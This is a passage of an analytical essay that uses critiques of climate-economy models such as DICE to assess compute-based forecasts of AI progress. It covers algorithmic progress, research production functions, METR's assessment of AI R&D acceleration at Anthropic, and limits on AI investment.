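where f is the strength of the feedbacks. If f is 0.6, warming is 3 °C. At 0.8 it is 6 °C, and at 0.9 it is 12 °C. A modest uncertainty about f therefore leaves a long tail of very high temperatures.

Weitzman averaged 22 studies and found about a 5% chance that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 7 °C of warming. After allowing for gases that warmer soils and permafrost might release, he estimated a roughly 5% chance of warming above 10 °C within about two centuries, and a roughly 1% chance of warming above 20 °C. He called these estimates extremely crude.

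A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. In an illustrative example, the chance of warming above 5 °C is 10% and the chance of warming above 10 °C is 1%. With a thin tail, where the probability falls tenfold with every further 5 °C, the chance of exceeding 40 °C is one in 100 million. With a fat tail, where it falls tenfold each time the warming doubles, that chance is one in 10,000. When harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, the rarest outcomes account for most of the expected loss, and the total may even be infinite. Economists call this result Weitzman's dismal theorem.

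He argued that fat tails are normal where experience is limited, because people who have never seen an extreme event can't know how quickly probability falls as events become more extreme. Simulations can easily miss such events. A set of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 disaster.

The damage function makes the problem harder to see. Weitzman compared the usual quadratic form with an exponential one that fits moderate warming equally well. When both are set to give a 3% loss at 3 °C, they are almost identical at 5 °C, but at 20 °C the quadratic form leaves 42% of consumption and the exponential form leaves 26%.

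Nordhaus replied that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure to harm as well as a fat tail. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three widely used models. Two gave the theorem no support, and the third supported it at low discount rates. The infinite loss is therefore doubtful, but Weitzman's advice to study the worst outcomes, even if that means doing less to refine the central forecast, doesn't depend on it.

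### One planner and perfect markets

Even with a reliable damage function, DICE would have a single decision-maker. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* explains that this planner has perfect foresight. The planner therefore knows in advance how the cost of cutting emissions will change and how much harm warming will do. Barrage and Nordhaus also assume that every country adopts the same carbon price, which they describe as highly optimistic.

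Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, argue that the standard approach treats greenhouse gases as the only serious market failure, assuming that other markets work well or that governments have already corrected them. Modelers who use this approach tend to recommend a carbon price and little else. The paper argues that markets for new technology don't work this way, because production often gets cheaper as it expands and early choices constrain later ones. Subsidies, standards and public investment may therefore achieve what a carbon price alone would not.

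The critics think these omissions usually make the recommended policy too weak. Assuming universal cooperation has the opposite effect, because it makes climate policy look cheaper and more effective than it would be.

Politics also affects how people use the results. According to Stern and colleagues, the first Trump administration used variants of these models to reduce the official social cost of carbon to $8 a tonne in 2030, then cited the lower figure when replacing a plan to limit power-station emissions.

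Stern and colleagues prefer what they call a guardrail approach. Governments first set a limit that avoids the worst risks, taking into account the cost of staying within it, and then look for the best combination of policies. Stern and colleagues also doubt that anyone should rely on an optimum that changes so easily. In 2018 Nordhaus reported that the best policy allowed more than 3 °C of warming by 2100. The 2023 version of his model, with a damage estimate almost twice as high and controls on more gases, gives 2.6 °C.

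### Treating policy as part of the system

Neither version of DICE explains why governments adopt the policies they do. Ou, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence to support cross-disciplinary climate change research* (2026), object that modellers often reduce a real mix of taxes, land-use rules and support for innovation to "stylized levers" such as a carbon price. Someone outside the model decides when these simplified policies take effect.

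Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, tried making policy an outcome of the model rather than an input. Researchers from several disciplines proposed feedbacks at a four-day workshop, and the team searched the literature for evidence and kept eight. In the resulting model, for instance, people tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, public support leads to a higher carbon price, and clean technology gets cheaper as more people use it. Feedbacks can also work against change, as when a small reform provokes an established industry to lobby against the next one.

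The team used two sets of historical data to decide which settings were plausible. The first combined opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. The second was an estimate that Sweden's carbon tax had reduced emissions by 12.5% in 2005. They then ran the model 100,000 times to 2100 and sorted the results into five groups.

| Group | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s |
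|---|---:|---:|
| Most common path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C |

With no climate policy, warming would have been 3.9 °C. The paths differed mainly in how quickly opinions spread, how readily political institutions responded and how well clean technology worked. Some effects had thresholds. If too few people supported climate policy at the start, no government encouraged the first clean power plants, so costs never began to fall with experience.

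The shares in the table aren't reliable probabilities. Eight years of opinion data say little about politics in 2070, the Swedish estimate had to stand in for the whole world, and historical data did nothing to narrow half of the 22 settings. The study is better evidence that making policy endogenous can change the answer a great deal. The baseline in DICE extends current policy indefinitely and reaches 3.6 °C, as warm as the rarest of Moore's five groups. (The two studies measure warming from slightly different starting dates.)

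### Why energy models underestimated solar power

Moore and colleagues note that standard energy models have repeatedly underpredicted the growth of renewable energy, because most extrapolate past behaviour in a straight line. Solar power is the best-known case. Felix Creutzig and colleagues, in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017), attributed its unexpected growth to rapid learning by manufacturers and policies that specifically supported solar.

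In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues measured part of the error. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that amounts to a fall of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

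The missing mechanism is a feedback loop between production and cost. Factories get better at making solar panels as they make more of them, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. By most estimates, the cost of a power technology falls by 2% to 20% each time total installed capacity doubles. If the figure is 20% and capacity grows by 40% a year, costs fall by about 10% a year. A model that fixes the rate of cost reduction in advance leaves out this loop, and one that also omits subsidies may leave out what starts it.

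DICE still fixes such a rate. In the model, the cost of the technologies that could replace all fossil fuels falls by 1% a year until 2050 and by 0.1% a year after that, however much anyone builds. These technologies include more than solar power, so their cost may well fall more slowly than solar's. But solar is a clear case in which forecasts underestimated the pace of change because they left out politics and technological feedback.

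### What the defenders reply

In a 2015 paper, Pindyck sets out the case for climate-economy models before rejecting it. The case is that every model simplifies, and that the climate and the economy interact in ways that are hard to follow without equations. Governments also have to choose policies somehow, and if they ask experts instead, each expert will rely on a mental model that nobody else can inspect.

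Pindyck answers that the equations are already expert opinion, only harder to recognise. He would rather ask a range of experts for the probability of a few disasters. In his example, there is a 20% chance that climate change reduces output by 10%, a 10% chance of a 30% reduction and a 5% chance of a 50% reduction. The expected loss is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5% of output

To get a social cost of carbon, Pindyck divides the discounted benefit of avoiding these disasters by the tonnes of emissions that countries would have to cut. He admits that this is also a model, which concedes much of the defenders' argument and narrows the dispute to how complicated a model should be. His version still relies on guesses, but it makes them easier to see.

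Barrage and Nordhaus also defend simplicity. They argue that more detail often makes a model less useful, and that a small model can show clearly what people give up today for the sake of the future.

The field has also developed ways to find its mistakes. Research teams share scenarios, or sets of assumptions about population, economic growth and emissions, so that they can run different models on the same futures. Ou and colleagues credit this work with major advances, though they find the existing tools slow and fragmented. Teams also compare their models directly. In one comparison, 30% of a 100-billion-tonne release of carbon was still in the atmosphere after a century, compared with 70% of a release fifty times as large. Earlier versions of DICE couldn't reproduce this difference because their equations implied the same share for any release. The 2023 version uses different equations,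 but it still handles the very largest releases poorly.

Comparing models with each other only reveals errors they don't share. If they all projected that solar costs would fall too slowly, comparing them would not have shown that they were all wrong.

### Where the damage estimates stand

Estimates of climate damage have generally risen since Pindyck wrote in 2013. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) rebuilt the calculation after a National Academies report found that US estimates no longer reflected the latest research. Its central estimate was $185 a tonne (range $44 to $413), compared with the US government's $51. That estimate used a discount rate of 2%, at which DICE now gives $176. The models agree fairly well at the same discount rate, but the damage estimate is less settled. Barrage and Nordhaus tested an alternative from the literature in which 3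 °C of warming costs 9% of output, about three times their own figure. This raised the social cost of carbon under the best policy from $50 to $124.

In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and colleagues published a much higher estimate in *Nature*. They projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, almost regardless of future emissions. Other researchers then found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly influenced the results. Without that country, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

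That doesn't show the low estimates are right. In February 2026, CleanTechnica's *How Climate Economics Got the Risks Wrong*, an opinion article, discussed a study by researchers associated with the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker. They argue that models underestimate the danger by using average temperatures and smooth curves, which leave out shocks and failures that spread. The article adds that models also leave out migration. About one million Syrian refugees reached Europe over several years, a tiny number compared with the EU's population of more than 500 million, but they changed politics in several countries. A damage function that measures only lost output would capture little of that political change.

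### Five faults to look for in AI models

The climate debate suggests five things to check in a compute-centric model.

1. Functions chosen without data. Nobody has observed most of the curve that GATE uses to turn effective compute into automated tasks, and a different shape could move the dates either way.
2. One planner in place of many actors. GATE's planner can redirect the world's money to AI at once. Real companies have to persuade lenders and customers first, which slows them down, though fear of losing to a rival could make them spend more than a planner would.
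3. Policy set from outside. None of the four models lets the effects of AI change what governments do about it.
4. Technical change mis-specified. Fixing the pace of algorithmic progress in advance, as Bio Anchors did, can make a forecast too slow, just as it did for solar costs. A modeller can also err the other way, by assuming that past returns to research will continue after experiment compute stops growing.
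5. Extreme outcomes left out. DICE has a crude damage function, and the AI models have none. A forecast of when a capability will arrive can do without one, but a recommendation about how fast to develop AI can't.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Pindyck's strongest example, the discount rate, hardly applies to AI timelines. The discount rate largely determines the social cost of carbon, but Bio Anchors, Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model forecast dates and don't involve weighing one generation's welfare against another's. GATE is the exception, because its planner chooses between consuming now and later.

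AI forecasters also find out sooner than climate economists when they are wrong. A forecast of how much AI speeds up programming can be proved wrong within months, while a climate damage estimate for 2100 may go untested for decades. This helps, but early results mostly test the early part of a forecast. A model could be right about coding in 2027 and still be wrong about how much compute it takes to automate everything else.

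Models of AI progress have less established science to rely on than DICE does. Half of DICE describes a physical system that scientists have measured, and even Pindyck accepts that they can argue coherently about how much warming to expect. No settled science connects compute to the share of human work a machine can do. Scaling laws are the nearest equivalent, but they predict test scores, and the step from test scores to jobs is more like DICE's damage function than a law of physics. Pindyck's complaint about invented curves therefore applies to more of an AI model than of DICE.

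The largest difference is that AI can speed up its own development. Solar panels get cheaper as people install them, but people still have to design the next generation. If AI does that work, a small error in the estimated returns to research matters far more than an error in the learning rate for solar. It can change whether a model predicts that software progress on a fixed number of chips will accelerate or slow down. Davidson's and METR's estimates disagree on this point.

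## Data, experiments and researchers: what one measure of progress hides

Whether software progress would accelerate on a fixed number of chips depends on what researchers need to make that progress. Effective compute doesn't show this, because it combines better algorithms, better training data and bigger training runs in a single number. Two developers can reach the same effective compute in different ways, and only one of them may be able to keep improving.

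### What effective compute adds together

Suppose one developer learns to train last year's model with a tenth of the compute, while another trains a new model with ten times as much. Each gains one order of magnitude of effective compute. But the first has only reduced the compute needed for a known ability, unless the method also works in larger models. Some methods don't. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which makes the large model's abilities much cheaper to use but does less to produce the next large model. *The Price of Progress* estimated a threefold annual gain in efficiency from falling prices, which include savings of this kind.

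Other gains appear only at large scale. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found that these innovations accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Innovations covered by other studies contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. They then compared designs at several sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used compute better than the older LSTM network, with an advantage that grew with scale. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

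Part of what forecasters record as better algorithms came from using more compute. If growth in training compute slowed, efficiency gains would slow too. A model that treats compute and efficiency as independent would keep those gains at the old rate, so its forecasts would be too early.

According to Epoch AI, most software progress may come from better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can also change estimates of this progress by nearly a factor of ten.

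### Data and gains that happen once

Data may run short. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and expects developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Under the usual scaling laws, the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, data must grow about 2.2-fold. At that rate, a developer who started with 15 trillion tokens would need 300 trillion in less than four years.

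Developers have partly got around this limit through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Rapid progress in those subjects is weak evidence about progress in fields where checking an answer takes months or requires a laboratory.

The move to reinforcement learning may also have given developers a boost they can't repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, found that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted results left out of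 the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. A forecaster who extends the faster trend assumes that developers will find something else as useful as reasoning.

### People or experiments

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and experiment compute runs the tests. Economists describe this kind of combination with a production function, an equation for how much a given mix of inputs yields. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a version from Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research:

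pace of research = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Doubling labour alone makes research 46% faster, doubling compute alone makes it 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. In this form, known as Cobb–Douglas, extra labour always helps by the same percentage, however few chips there are to go round. A more general equation drops that assumption:

research output = [β × L<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − β) × K<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

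L is labour, K is experiment compute and β is the weight on labour. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Kwa compares inputs with a low σ to left and right shoes, and inputs with a high σ to butter and margarine. When σ is 1, the equation becomes Cobb–Douglas. The table shows how much research output rises if AI multiplies labour while compute stays the same, with equal weight on each.

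| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.6 | 4.6 | about 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on how the mix of staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed as compute got cheaper relative to salaries. With research compute measured in the ordinary way, σ was about 2.6, so AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. They then assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest current models, and measured compute by how many such experiments a company could run. On that measure σ was about zero, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra chips.

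The data cover only four companies over a decade in which people did nearly all the research, so neither estimate is a reliable guide to what thousands of automated researchers would do. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found support the lower estimate, since small experiments can miss them. But researchers routinely use scaling laws to predict the results of large runs from small ones, which they couldn't do if only full-size experiments were informative, so a σ of exactly zero is hard to believe.

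Even with plenty of chips, some steps have to wait for others. If a project takes ten weeks and four of them are a training run that nobody can shorten, an unlimited number of researchers could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Forecasters therefore distinguish between having more researchers and having faster ones. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as equivalent in usefulness to having staff who do four hours of work in every hour. This is more useful than quadrupling the headcount, because larger teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. The estimates of labour uplift below refer to this serial acceleration.

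### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For years outsiders could test these equations against little except public benchmark scores and company surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better access, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

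The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

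*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before also fits quite well. A jump brings forecast dates forward once, while a steeper trend keeps bringing them forward. The error bars are too wide to rule out a combination of the two.

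METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Hiring may be one of them. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named it the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

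AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to tell whether labour or compute was the limit. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a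 job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Published numbers support the benchmark trend, but the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra built Bio Anchors and now works at METR, but took no part in the assessment.

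The calculation measures progress in effective compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) and algorithms improve tenfold (1 order), for a total of 1.7. Doubling the pace raises the total to 3.4. Compute still supplies 0.7, so algorithms must supply 2.7, or 2.7 times their old rate. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

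Labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal exponents of 0.5, so without extra compute, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up. For a speed-up of between 2 and 3, that is between 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 and 3<sup>2</sup> = 9.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that it now has to be about 10. The values for research difficulty given earlier, where each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 20%, could produce that figure. If the faster pace has left algorithms twice as efficient as they would otherwise be, holding it takes 1.25<sup>2</sup>, or 1.56, times as much labour, which raises an uplift of 6.25 (the square of 2.5) to about 10. Three extra doublings instead of one would raise it to 24, and a full year at the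 doubled pace, with Epoch AI's rates, would raise it to nearly 80. This last step therefore depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, but the number comes from informal Slack polls. METR gave the polls little weight because people had put little thought into their answers.

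Kwa reached a lower figure from records of merged code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift was 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8. That estimate drops to about 2 if AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same result and helps less with the most important code. It rises from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast. By the same formula, a tenfold uplift would take 100 times as much code, or ten times as much code and a tenfold speed-up in everything else.

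Models have improved since June, so the two estimates could both be right. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a better model helps. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they tried to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The gain is large, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured result, and most of a researcher's work is harder to measure.

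### Whether extra chips did part of the work

Cotra's argument assumes that AI labour had to produce the speed-up without extra experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, rejects that assumption. Ideas are worth little until somebody tests them, so a company whose researchers become K times as productive has a strong incentive to give them K times as much experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute.

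With Greenblatt's exponents, the combined effect is K<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup> = K, with labour contributing 55% and compute 45%. If METR's 80% is split the same way, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, experiment compute for 36%, and everything else for the remaining 20%.

The same assumption lowers the uplift needed in Cotra's argument. If experiment compute rises in step with labour, an uplift of 2.5 rather than 6.25 is enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The lower figure is close to Kwa's estimate from code.

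The objection is incomplete, because only compute growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration. Kwa puts the growth of compute at threefold a year, and if experiment compute was already tripling before October 2025, another tripling doesn't explain the acceleration. Extra chips also become harder to get, or have to come from training runs and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli accepts that the cost probably rises but would be shocked if Anthropic had been slow to reallocate its chips. For labour to deserve 80% of the credit and compute 20%, experiment compute would have to grow by only K<sup>0.31</sup>, which with a fourfold uplift is about 1.5 times the trend instead of four times. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

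Some of the disagreement is about how to assign credit for faster research. Suppose AI triples effective research labour and compute also triples. The extra labour alone would make research 1.8 times as fast and the extra compute alone 1.6 times, while together they make it three times as fast. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had produced more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. The split still matters to forecasters, because a new model can multiply labour within weeks, while more chips have to be manufactured.

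Tadepalli has shown that METR's findings are compatible with an AI share below half, but has not shown that the share is below half. Better records could settle the question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company wants to make public. If that data went back to 2024 and separated experiments from final training runs, it would show whether experiment compute rose above its trend.

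### Engineering and judgement

Having more code and chips doesn't give a company good ideas. In a passage Kwa quotes, Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". A company can double its pace while people still come up with the best ideas, as long as AI does most of the engineering and lets them test many more of their ideas.

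A tenfold uplift is harder to accept, because if AI helps little with choosing ideas, it has to speed up the rest of the work enormously. Suppose choosing ideas takes a tenth of a researcher's time on each project, and AI doesn't reduce that time. Output could then rise at most tenfold, even if AI did everything else instantly. But Anthropic's description dates from April, and later models may help more with choosing ideas.

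### Which way the bias runs

A model that leaves out AI's help with research, as Bio Anchors did and GATE mostly does, tends to give dates that are too late. In the earlier base example, the gap of four orders of magnitude took 3.7 years to close. With a labour uplift of three and no extra experiment compute, algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast and the gap closes in 2.7 years.

A model that includes AI's help but ignores data and experiment compute can instead overestimate progress, especially if chip supply stops growing. In that case, closing the gap in the base example took 8.4 years, assuming algorithms kept improving threefold a year. But if half the growth in research effort had come from experiment compute, algorithmic progress would eventually slow by half, and closing the gap could take up to 17 years. AI researchers might make up for that slowdown if σ is 2.6, but not if it is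 zero.

METR's evidence suggests that the first error is more likely for the next year or two, while companies are still adding chips quickly. The second error matters more for forecasts that depend on software progress continuing after chips, or problems with checkable answers, run short.

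## Investment, electricity and permits

Growth in computing power can stall because nobody will pay for more chips, factories can't make them quickly enough, or there are no buildings with the power to run them. GATE is the only one of the four models that calculates how much a society would choose to spend on AI, and it represents most of the physical obstacles as a single cost that rises with the speed of expansion. In practice, lenders, chipmakers, utilities and town councils can each delay or stop an expansion.

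### What the planner would spend

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) calculates that GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The planner spends early because it knows in advance what automation will be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every job would capture much of that. So bringing full automation forward by even one year could justify spending trillions of dollars now.

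Companies spend far less. The last two rows of the table come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers the companies with the largest data centres.

| | Investment | Share of world output |
|---|---:|---:|
| GATE's planner, 2025 | $25 trillion | 24% |
| The same, with research spillovers and uncertainty | about $16 trillion | 15% |
| Largest data-centre companies, 2025 | $416 billion | 0.4% |
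| Largest data-centre companies, 2026 | $777 billion | 0.7% |

The comparison is rough because the company figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out spending by other chip buyers. Even so, the planner spends about 60 times as much as these companies did in 2025.

That money would buy much less than 60 times as much computing power. Suppose the chips society adds each year already equal its existing stock. On GATE's default cost curve, spending 60 times as much would add chips only 3.7 times as fast, because most of the extra money would go to the added cost of expanding quickly. In the model, that cost uses up real resources, but in a real market much of it would be higher prices, which would increase chipmakers' profits and give them a reason to build more factories.

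### Private returns and uncertainty

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with the model's optional settings. Counting only a tenth of research spending, to allow for spillovers, barely changed the 2025 figure. Adding a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks had a larger effect. Together, the two changes reduced the model's investment figure to 15% of world output, which is still about 20 times what the largest companies are spending in 2026.

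The first change has a small effect, probably in part because it applies only to research, not to buying chips. The planner counts everything a chip produces as a gain, while a company counts only what customers pay. Suppose AI does a job that is worth $100 to a customer and costs $10 to run, but competition keeps the price at $15. Society gains $90, but the developer earns only $5 towards its chips and research.

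Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations, including future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the unknown cost of robots, and investors' tendency to assume that life will go on as before. They admit that they can't identify the main one. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. It is at least as plausible that investors do see something, because a model whose first-year figure is 60 times too high is weak evidence that they are wrong.

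Epoch AI replies in its documentation that GATE calculates the best allocation of money, so its early figures can differ greatly from what people spend today. That is a fair defence of GATE as a benchmark, but it also implies that the model is unsuitable for forecasting investment.

Davidson's model errs in the opposite direction. In it, spending on AI chips doubles every three years, which is growth of only 26% a year. The largest companies' capital spending has recently grown by about 70% a year, a rate that doubles it in 16 months.

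### What the reviewers wanted changed

Golub's review for Epoch AI recommends adding taxes, subsidies and other influences that make real investment differ from the planner's. Golub thinks these could have large effects on timelines and would be fairly easy to add. Some of them raise investment. Where one company may end up with most of a market, each has a reason to overspend now in the hope of monopoly profits later. Golub also thinks it isn't obvious that private companies do too little AI research, since they don't compensate everyone else for the risks they impose.

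In another review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt argues that the GATE model is much too cautious. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt says that GATE in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people, including AI that could speed up the building of chip factories.

Potlogea and Ho answer that criticism from both sides supports a moderate position. But the two reviews concern different parts of the model, so they don't cancel out. Golub's is about who decides how much to spend, and Greenblatt's is about how much progress the money buys. GATE could overestimate early investment, underestimate how much AI helps research, and still produce a reasonable date by luck.

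### Cash, credit and fear of a bubble

Unlike the planner, a company has to pay for investment from its own cash, by borrowing or by selling shares. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their businesses generate before investment. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026.

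Four of the biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), spent more than they generated that quarter, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet would have reached that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, so both got there early, though a single quarter can be unusual.

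Suppose spending caught up with cash when both were $800 billion a year. If the trends continued, the companies would need about $380 billion in outside funding a year later, and $1.1 trillion the year after that. According to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026), the same five companies had already raised $255 billion by early June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. FactSet (2026) reports that they are also leasing more of what they use, which spreads the cost over time.

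Lenders and shareholders can stop funding AI investment. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. According to S&P Global (2026), an investment boom typically continues until the next project earns less than it costs to finance, after which companies cut back and absorb what they have built. GATE has no interest rates, so it can't model this kind of cutback.

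The case for a bubble is far from proven. The five companies in Epoch AI's comparison are still profitable, and increasingly so, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, although the company pays at the start. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the latest results from Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

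The forecasts in Vanguard's series show spending reaching about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and staying near that level until 2030. Analysts' record gives little reason to trust the forecast that spending will level off. The Next Web (2026) reports that their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But a long pause in growth is possible, and none of the four models would predict it. At GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year, if companies stopped buying chips altogether, they would still have about half of their computing power after two years.

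### Rivals, secrets and governments

GATE has one decision-maker, so it leaves out rivalry between companies. In a standard economic model of a contest, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth $100 billion, two evenly matched companies spend $25 billion each, while five spend $16 billion each. Total spending therefore rises from $50 billion to $80 billion, but the largest single budget falls. Timelines depend on the largest training run, so more competition could increase AI investment and still lengthen them.

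Market power can raise or lower investment. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A dominant company can limit supply to keep prices high, which reduces the number of chips it needs. But it also keeps more of the benefit from its research, so it has a stronger reason to fund that research.

Secrecy also raises total research spending while reducing the progress from each dollar. A company that can hide a discovery earns more from it and will spend more looking for the next one, but its rivals have to make the same discovery again. GATE leaves out both effects because it assumes a planner who shares every discovery immediately.

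*GATE*'s list of things it can't capture also includes companies' decisions to withhold new capabilities or rush their release. A withheld model brings in no revenue, which makes it harder to raise money for the next one. But if the company uses the model for its own research, capabilities can advance without any unusual change in sales.

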